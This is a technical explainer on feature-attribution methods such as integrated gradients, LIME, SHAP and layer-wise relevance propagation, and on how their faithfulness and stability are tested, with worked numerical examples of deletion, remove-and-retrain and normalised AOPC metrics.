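# Faithfulness and Robustness as Tests of Feature-Importance Explanations, and Why Faithfulness Has Been Studied More

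## What feature-importance explanations are and the two questions asked of them

A feature-importance explanation, also called a feature attribution, is a list of scores for one prediction of a machine-learning model. Each score measures how much one part of the input contributed to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one because it counts against flu. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models, and found that feature importance was the most common kind of explanation.

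The model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns a number, such as the probability that a loan applicant will default. It contains values called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the known answers in a set of examples. A feature is one of the inputs, such as the applicant's income, a word in an article, or a pixel in a photograph. In symbols, the model f takes an input x with d features and returns f(x), and the explanation is a vector of d scores, φ₁ to φ_d, one for each feature. A person can work out what a model does by reading three weights, but not a hundred million, so people use the explanation instead.

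The law sometimes requires an explanation. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send a notice listing the "principal reasons" for the refusal (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A bank that uses a feature-importance method to supply those reasons needs to know whether the scores match what the model does, and whether they stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a trivial detail of the application or the randomness in training.

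### How the methods compute scores

The simplest methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output rises as one feature rises while the others stay fixed. Slope times feature value gives a score much like the "coefficient times value" that statisticians inspect in a linear model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how this can go wrong. Take a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although x is the only thing that could have moved the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ (a neutral reference input, such as an all-black image), moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the slopes along the way:

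φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′), the whole difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of an input, randomly removing words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the importance scores.

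SHAP scores features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It reveals the features one at a time and records how much the model's expected output changes at each step. A feature's score is its average change over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only this rule meets three conditions they consider desirable, one being that the scores add up to the model's output. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so in practice people use approximations.

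Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a neural network's output, which it treats as a quantity of "relevance", and works backwards through the layers. At each step it divides a unit's relevance among the units of the layer below, typically in proportion to what each one fed forward. The total stays the same at every layer, so the scores of the input pixels or words sum to the output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines the method as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and several different solutions can satisfy them.

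### Why there is usually no answer key

We can check a model's prediction that a photograph shows a cat against the photograph's label, but we have no such label for an explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying VXAI* that a correct explanation to compare against would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which we lack. Human judgment can't replace this label because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation wouldn't need it.

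Checking whether an explanation makes sense doesn't help either. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on posts it had not seen in training. LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This explanation was probably accurate, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could easily have learned to rely on it. Conversely, Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a flawed model and a flawed explanation method can together produce a sensible-looking heatmap.

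Sundararajan and colleagues report that, with every empirical test they could think of, they could not tell whether bad scores were caused by the model, the attribution method, or the unnatural inputs the test had created.

Even complete knowledge of the model may not settle which explanation is right. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which outputs 1 for the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input and so limits the output. The Shapley rule behind SHAP gives each feature half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

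So researchers mostly test for properties that a good explanation ought to have.

### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg take this to mean the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues take it to mean the model's behaviour on a particular input. The difference matters when two programs compute the same function by different steps, because they behave alike but arguably reason differently. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) notes that no formal definition is universally accepted, and Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The most widely used test is the deletion test, which removes features in order of claimed importance and measures how the output changes.

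Robustness is the umbrella term for two kinds of stability. It concerns the explanation and not the model's accuracy under attack.

Input stability means that similar inputs with the same prediction get similar explanations. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) define a measure of it in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. For an input x, they take all the data points within a chosen distance that receive the same output as x, and compute either the largest or the average distance between those points' explanations and the explanation of x. The measure includes only points with the same output because, if a small change to the input flips the prediction, the explanation should ideally change too.

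Training stability means that models which differ only in the random elements of their training give similar explanations for the same input. These elements include the initial weights and the order of the training data. A number called the random seed fixes them all, so changing the seed produces a different model. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, call models equivalent if their accuracies do not differ significantly, and they compare explanations only on inputs for which all the equivalent models predict the same class. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, call such inputs compatible. On a compatible input, neither accuracy nor the prediction gives a reason to prefer one equivalent model to another, so if their explanations differ, reporting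 just one of them is an arbitrary choice.

This requirement differs from implementation invariance, an axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues that requires identical explanations for networks that return identical outputs on every possible input. Models trained from different seeds hardly ever agree that completely. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom and so does SHAP, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), while layer-wise relevance propagation does not. It is debatable whether violating the axiom is a defect. Bogaert and colleagues report the objection that two different algorithms can reach the same solution, in which case it isn't obvious that they should share an explanation.

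Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show how little this has to do with faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users quickly do better with its help because they trust the nicer-looking explanations, but none of the highlighting reflects how the model reached its decision.

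### The same properties under other names

The terminology is inconsistent. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that papers use the same term for different quantities and also give one quantity several names. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) found "sensitivity", "robustness" and "stability" used for overlapping ideas and proposed "robustness" to cover them all. It also covers robustness to the settings of the explanation method itself, such as the number of altered copies that LIME draws. The three surveys' terms correspond roughly as follows.

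| Property | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | correctness | faithfulness, fidelity | no separate term |
| Input stability | continuity | robustness, sensitivity | robustness to input perturbations |
| Training stability | part of consistency | part of sensitivity to model perturbations | part of robustness to model changes |
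| Plausibility | coherence | no separate term | no separate term |

Several of these terms have other meanings in the literature. "Sensitivity" usually refers to a fault, but Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a desirable property: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" to mean that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more, a requirement unrelated to random seeds. "Completeness" can mean that the scores add up to the change in output or that the explanation covers all of the model's behaviour, and Shanklin and colleagues find that some authors use it as a synonym for faithfulness. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, call rankings "unreliable" when they flip on retraining, whereas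 other authors apply "reliability" to the tests of faithfulness.

Many researchers treat instability as evidence of unfaithfulness. If this were right, there would be only one question to ask of an explanation instead of two. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing them all. Two of the consequences they state are that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs, or for models that make the same decisions. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) also reflects this view, citing earlier work that measured faithfulness by comparing a model's scores with those of a distilled version, a second model trained to imitate the first.

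### Two models that agree and explanations that don't

A small example shows why there are two questions. Suppose a data set contains two nearly identical features, x₁ and x₂, such as the readings of two thermometers in the same room. Model A computes 2x₁, and model B computes 2x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ are almost equal on all realistic data, the models make almost the same predictions, and no accuracy score will distinguish them.

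Both models output 2 for the input (1, 1), and we explain this prediction relative to the baseline (0, 0). Model A has slopes of 2 and 0, so multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives (2, 0). Integrated gradients gives the same result because the slopes are constant along the path from the baseline to the input. For a linear model, assuming independent features, SHAP reduces to each weight times the feature's difference from its average, which is also (2, 0) when the averages are zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to weight times value here, so it gives (2, 0) as well. For model B, all of these methods return (0, 2).

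To run the deletion test, set one feature at a time to its baseline value of 0.

| Model | Explanation | Output with x₁ deleted | Output with x₂ deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2x₁ | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| B: 2x₂ | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

In both cases, deleting the top-ranked feature eliminates the prediction, and deleting the other feature changes nothing. Each explanation is fully faithful to its own model, yet the two rank different features first. If A and B came from the same training procedure with different seeds, the method would fail any test of training stability. Caraker and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for correlated features.

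A method that returns (1, 0) for every model and every input is perfectly stable in both senses. But it is unfaithful to model B, because B ignores x₁ and still outputs 2 when x₁ is deleted. So neither faithfulness nor stability implies the other.

The same split appears when the input changes and the model stays fixed. Suppose model C has a third feature and computes 2x₁ when x₃ is below 0.5 and 2x₂ otherwise. The inputs (1, 1, 0.49) and (1, 1, 0.51) are neighbours, and both get an output of 2. Slope times value gives (2, 0, 0) for the first and (0, 2, 0) for the second, and a deletion test supports both. The explanation changes abruptly because the model switches features at x₃ = 0.5. Subhash and colleagues make the general point that a faithful explanation of a quickly changing function may also need to change quickly.

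A defender of stability can reply that, in the case of A and B, the methods above treated the features as independent when they plainly aren't. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP using conditional expectations, so learning x₂ also changes the estimate of x₁. Under that definition, learning either copy first moves model A's expected output from 0 to about 2, and learning the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of roughly (1, 1), and the calculation for B gives the same result, so the explanations no longer disagree. But x₂ now has a score of 1 for model A, which never uses it, and deleting x₂ from A still changes nothing. The scores now show which features carry information about the output, which is reasonable to want but is not what the deletion test measures.

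The example also casts doubt on the idea that models with the same decisions must get the same explanation. By that standard, the method that produced (2, 0) and (0, 2) is faulty, even though each list is exactly right about its own model. The idea avoids this problem if "the same decisions" also covers inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0), because A outputs 2 there and B outputs 0. But in practice, almost no two models trained from different seeds make the same decisions in this broader sense, so this version of the idea almost never applies to retraining.

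## Testing faithfulness by deleting the top-ranked features

If an explanation correctly identifies the features a model relied on, then deleting those features should change the output more than deleting others would. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a general procedure for images, and most later deletion tests follow roughly the same steps:

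1. Rank the features by their scores, most important first.
2. Replace the top feature with something uninformative, such as random noise or a blank.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Replace the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue down the ranking.
5. Summarise the recorded outputs in one number, and average that number over many inputs.
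6. Repeat everything with a random ranking, to see how far the output falls when the deletions use no knowledge of the model.

Samek and colleagues summarise the outputs with the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original input, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k replacements, and L is the number of replacements. If the output falls steeply at the start, the AOPC is large.

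Suppose a classifier reads the review "A wonderful, moving little film" and outputs the probability that it is positive. The output is 0.10 when all five words are blank, and each word adds a fixed amount: 0.35 for "wonderful", 0.25 for "moving", 0.15 for "film", 0.05 for "little" and nothing for "a". The full review therefore gets 0.90. Because the model only adds these amounts, they are the correct importance scores for the five words.

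| Order of deletion | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 deletions | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 0.90, 0.55, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Random ranking, on average | 0.90, 0.74, 0.58, 0.42, 0.26, 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correct ranking reversed | 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the drops from 0.90 are 0, 0.35, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.80. They add up to 3.30, and dividing by six gives an AOPC of 0.55. All three curves start and end at the same height, so the AOPC depends only on how early each curve falls. To interpret the 0.55, we need to compare it with the 0.40 that a random ranking gets.

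Samek and colleagues ran the procedure on 5,040 images from each of three data sets. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, filled the 100 top-ranked squares with random colours one after another, and repeated this ten times to average out the randomness. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of them had helped to invent, did best on all three data sets. Heatmaps made from gradients did worst, and on SUN397 they did worse than a random ranking. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having been trained on a different collection of photographs, which made its gradients unreliable on SUN397. Unfamiliar inputs are also a problem for the deletion test.

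### Other measures built on the same idea

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use the area under the curve instead of the area over it, and add a second curve that runs the other way:

Deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x with the top fraction t removed) dt

Insertion = ∫₀¹ f(an empty image with the top fraction t restored) dt

A good explanation has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. For the film review, the correct ranking has a deletion area of 0.32 and an insertion area of 0.68, while a random ranking averages 0.50 on both.

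For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, work with a rationale r, a set of words that supposedly supports the prediction. If m(x) is the probability the model gives to its predicted class, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the predicted probability drops without it, and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because the rationale alone gives almost the same probability as the full text. If the rationale is "wonderful, moving", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. To test a list of scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as rationales and average the results.

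They applied this to a classifier of film reviews, for which they also had passages that people had marked as evidence. LIME's scores matched the human markings barely better than random scores did (0.280 against 0.259, where 1 is perfect), but LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores. Attention weights, which are numbers the model uses to combine words, were more plausible than LIME's scores, matching the markings at 0.417, but less faithful by this test, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129.

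All of these measures use only the order of the features. If we doubled every score in the film review example, none of the results would change. Two other measures also use the sizes of the scores. The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues sets a whole group of features S to baseline values at once, and compares the change in output with the group's total score:

corr over S of ( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

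The groups are all the same size. There are usually too many to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues sample some at random and accept that the estimate may be inaccurate.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the explanation as a forecast and measure its squared error:

infidelity = E[ (Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

The vector I contains the amount to subtract from each feature, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. Iᵀφ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the rest is the actual change. In the film review example, with one word deleted at a time, the correct scores have an infidelity of 0. Doubling the scores raises the infidelity to 0.042, while the faithfulness correlation stays at its maximum of 1.

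Yeh and colleagues also derive the explanation with the lowest infidelity, which depends on the distribution of the perturbation I. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this explanation as a generalised least-squares solution. If I changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the solution is the gradient. If I deletes random groups of features with a particular weighting, multiplying the solution by the feature values gives the Shapley values that SHAP approximates. The choice of perturbations therefore in effect determines which method scores best, so a low infidelity matters only if there was an independent reason to care about those perturbations.

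### Deleted inputs look unlike the training data

A classifier's output may fall just because a photograph full of grey squares is unlike anything it saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50, a standard classifier that correctly labels 76.68% of ImageNet test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New copies of ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with damaged images.

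Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to remove and retrain (ROAR). They use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and train five new models from scratch on each version of the data. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the method. They did this for 18 ways of computing importance scores, on three data sets.

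Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) all did worse than a random ranking, on every data set and at every level of removal. Without retraining, the same three methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both make 15 noisy copies of the image and compute a map for each, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps, while VarGrad takes their variance. SmoothGrad, which takes a plain average of the maps, was no better than random.

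This result does not show that integrated gradients is unfaithful, because the retrained models are different from the one that produced the explanations, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That seems right, but if accuracy does not fall, the original model may still have relied on those pixels. For example, (2, 0) is the correct explanation of the model that computes 2x₁ from two thermometers in the same room. If we delete x₁ and retrain, the new model learns to use x₂, accuracy stays the same, and the correct explanation gets the worst possible result. *GANMEX* (2020) distinguishes AOPC, which measures a particular model, from remove-and-retrain, which indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set.

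The experiment Hooker and colleagues used to validate their method has the same weakness. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone. They concluded that only retraining exposed the bad ranking.

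However, the equation that generates the data also adds a shared noise term to all 16 features. They trained a least-squares model, and the best fit for such a model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore did rely on the 12 features, and the test without retraining correctly registered their loss. Although the ranking was a poor guide to which features carry information, it was a much better guide to which ones the model used.

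Retraining also introduces new errors. The pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. For example, removing the top-ranked pixels from a bird photograph may leave a bird-shaped hole that the new model can learn from. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that remove-and-retrain and a related test called ROAD are persistently biased in favour of blurry maps.

### Training a model to expect gaps

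The random deletions in Hooker and colleagues' experiment suggest a fix that takes less computation. If a model is trained on inputs with random gaps, inputs with gaps are no longer unlike its training data, and random gaps can't reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) trains a copy of the model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input. It then tests an explanation by deleting a random selection of the top-ranked features from the copy's input, never exceeding that share. One round of extra training is enough to test every explanation method.

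To check whether the test works, they needed explanations whose correct order they already knew, so they mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the output of an established method, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. The next table shows how well each test recovered this order for a ResNet classifier on two image collections. A value of −1 means perfect agreement, and +1 means the test exactly reversed the order. Grad-CAM is a method that highlights broad regions of an image.

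| Explanations and images | Plain deletion | Remove and retrain | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | +0.81 | +0.99 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | +0.63 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, both of the older tests mostly preferred the noisier explanations, and even F-Fidelity scored only −0.60. But all the tests recovered the correct order when Zheng and colleagues deleted the least important parts of the images first. On short film-review sentences, plain deletion was close to perfect whether the most or the least important features were deleted first. The problem may therefore be much worse for some kinds of input than for others, and a tester can check with this noise experiment before trusting a deletion score.

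The further-trained copy is still not the original model, although it is presumably closer to it than a model trained from scratch. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by giving the extra training to the model that people will use. It fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on text with words masked out. Performance did not drop on any of 16 data sets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked text no longer counted as unfamiliar. This looks like the cleanest of the repairs because it tests the model in use, but it requires control over the training, which an outside auditor does not have.

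### Redundant features hide each other

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains either of two words, and 0 otherwise. If the text contains both, deleting one word leaves the output at 1, while deleting both lowers it to 0. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalized AOPC* that no pair of importance scores can match this behaviour. Each score must equal 0, the effect of deleting its word alone, but the two must add up to 1, the effect of deleting both.

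They also show that redundancy limits how high a deletion score can be. One of their models computes 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄). When all four features are present, even the best order of deletion produces cumulative drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.60. No explanation of this model can score higher, however faithful it is. If we replace each "or" with "and", deleting one feature disables its pair, so the drops become 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and the average rises to 0.925.

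Photographs contain a lot of redundancy because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring a small region is a poor way to delete it, since a good classifier can usually infer the missing detail from the surroundings. Yeh and colleagues suggest deleting whole squares instead of scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues measure accuracy at many levels of deletion and look for a sudden fall, which may mark the point where the last copy of some information was removed. Both ideas help when the copies are close together or high in the ranking. If an explanation ranks one copy at the top and the other at the bottom, the curve will stay flat through most of the deletions, and the explanation will score poorly because of the redundancy.

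### The replacement value

Deleting a feature always means replacing it with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) describe how replacing deleted pixels with black makes bright pixels seem more important, because turning them black changes the image more than turning dark pixels black. A pixel that is already black can't be deleted at all. Explanations that do well on such a test often leave out dark objects, such as a black dog.

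Other replacements also have problems. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of image restored onto a plain background for a balloon. They therefore start the insertion curve from a blurred image, but use a constant colour for deletion because blurring removes too little. Bhatt and colleagues mention using the average of the training data as a baseline, or realistic values from a generative model. Hsieh and colleagues object that the test then inherits the generative model's biases, and that an accurate model isn't always available.

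Hsieh and colleagues avoid deletion altogether. They look for the smallest change, confined to a set of features S, that is enough to change the predicted class:

ε(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ = 0 outside S

If S contains the features that matter, a tiny change to them should be enough to change the prediction, so ε(S) should be small. Changing the prediction through only the remaining features should require a much larger change, so ε for those should be large. To test a full ranking, the paper lets S be the top K features, plots both quantities as K grows, and computes the areas under the curves. It calls both quantities "Robustness", meaning the robustness of the prediction, not the stability of the explanation.

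This approach can detect important features that deletion misses. In an image of a white handwritten "2" on a black background, some of the black areas matter because filling them in would turn the digit into a 0, 8 or 9. A test that deletes pixels by turning them black can't show that these areas matter, because their pixels are already black.

The measure's weakness is that finding the smallest change exactly is intractable for modern networks. Hsieh and colleagues instead use an adversarial attack, an algorithm that searches for small changes that alter a model's prediction. The attack finds a change that works but can't guarantee that no smaller one exists, so two explanations with similar results might switch ranks under a stronger attack. The measure also detects only changes of class, so it would miss a feature that moves a probability from 0.99 to 0.60. I would treat it as a useful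 check on a deletion test, especially where no natural "missing" value exists.

### Scores from different models are hard to compare

Researchers often use deletion scores to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues show why this can mislead, using two linear models with four features, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

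Both output 1, and in both cases the weights are the correct explanation. Deleting features in the correct order gives f₁ drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but f₂ scores higher because it depends mostly on one feature. (Edin and colleagues leave out the zero at the start of the curve, which Samek and colleagues include. By their formula the film review would get 0.66 instead of 0.55, so even two figures labelled AOPC may not be comparable.)

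The highest AOPC that any ranking can achieve also differs between real models. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, it was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

The repair is to rescale each score between the worst and best that are possible for that model and input:

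normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the film review example, the correct ranking scores 1, the reversed ranking 0 and the average random ranking 0.5. Finding the two limits exactly requires trying every order of deletion, which is feasible for about a dozen words at most. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up an order one word at a time and keeps only the few most promising candidates. The search took about ten minutes on one high-end graphics processor for a text of 512 tokens, or word pieces.

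Normalising mostly changes comparisons between models. Edin and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means no change. For sufficiency on long Yelp reviews, the agreement was 0.97 for rankings of explanation methods but 0.47 for rankings of models. For comprehensiveness on news articles, it was 0.90 for methods and 0.25 for models. They found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared raw scores across models and whose conclusions now need checking. Someone who only wants to choose between LIME and SHAP for a single model can probably skip the normalisation.

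### Different measures prefer different explanations

Deletion and insertion favour different maps, even though they look like two versions of the same test. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore useful secondary information early. In that paper's comparisons, its own method did best on deletion and the method of Petsiuk and colleagues did especially well on insertion.

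Better experiments would not resolve this disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features that outputs 20 when all are present, and compared three explanations of that output. Lower scores are better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher scores are better for comprehensiveness. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
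|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The first lists exactly how far the output falls when we delete each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features are nearly useless without the others, and if we keep only those two, the output is 1. The third explanation scores best on comprehensiveness because deleting its top two features leaves only that nearly useless pair. The example has no measurement error, and the model's behavior isn't unusual, since adding a feature never lowers the output.

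Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims. A list of scores can be read as a claim about how far the output will move, which features the prediction depends on, or which features are enough to support it. Asking for a faithful explanation doesn't specify which claim to test, so the choice has to depend on what people use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in score among the factors by the Shapley rule, and reporting the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The method therefore already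 includes a definition of faithfulness, which its designers didn't have to defend.

One purpose of these notices is to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve. That purpose probably requires that the refusal depended on the named factors, which is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency. Replacing deleted features with values from an approved profile also makes more sense than replacing them with zeros, because the approved profile describes an applicant the bank would accept.

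### What a good score establishes about one model

Suppose a model has learned to handle missing features, and an explanation of its output scores well above a random ranking and close to the highest possible value. This is good evidence that the top-ranked features, as a group, affect this model's output for this input when the tester replaces them with the chosen substitute. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can act on that evidence.

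A good deletion score is much weaker evidence about the bottom-ranked features. One of them may duplicate a top-ranked feature, and the model would use it just as readily. A lender who takes a low importance score for postcode as proof that postcode plays no part could be badly wrong if another feature carries the same information. Unless the test was infidelity or faithfulness correlation, its score also covers only the order of the features, so it can't support a statement such as "income mattered twice as much as age".

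A deletion test also doesn't show how the model reaches its output, because it uses only the outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg want an explanation to match the model's reasoning process, so for them even a perfect score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful.

Treating the score as a target is also risky. Edin and colleagues use beam search to find the highest possible AOPC, and the feature ranking it produces will match or beat almost any explanation method on the test. That ranking could itself be used as the explanation, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* recommends optimising explanations in a similar way. This is reasonable when the model handles missing features properly. With an ordinary model, the search may instead find the deletions that confuse the model most, and the ranking would then reveal more about how the model reacts to damaged inputs than about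 its original prediction.

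## Testing stability when the input changes slightly

An input-stability test changes the input so little that the prediction stays the same, and it records what happens to the explanation, whereas a deletion test records what happens to the output. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives a medical reason for testing stability. Suppose a doctor uses a heatmap of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second image looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its heatmap highlights a different location, the doctor can't tell which location to trust.

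Most tests follow roughly these steps:

1. Compute the explanation of the original input.
2. Change the input slightly, for example by adding faint noise, or find a similar input in the data set.
3. Run the model on the new input, and discard it if the predicted class is different.
4. Compute the explanation of the new input.
5. Measure the distance between the two explanations.
6. Repeat this for many new inputs, and report the largest or the average distance.

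Some methods need to be run repeatedly on the same input before it is changed. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its scores for one input can differ between runs, and a tester who skips this check will mistake that noise for a reaction to the changed input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) runs LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four data sets, and measures how far down the ranking the order of the features can be trusted. For a random forest, SHAP's order held at least as far down as LIME's on every input in two of the data sets, and on 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two.

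### Four ways to measure the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and look for the worst case nearby:

L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

This is an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, the highest rate at which the scores can change near x. No particular value counts as good, so they use it only to compare methods. They search for the maximum by trying up to 200 new inputs, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A tiny change has little meaning in categorical data, such as criminal records, so there they compare each input with similar real cases instead.

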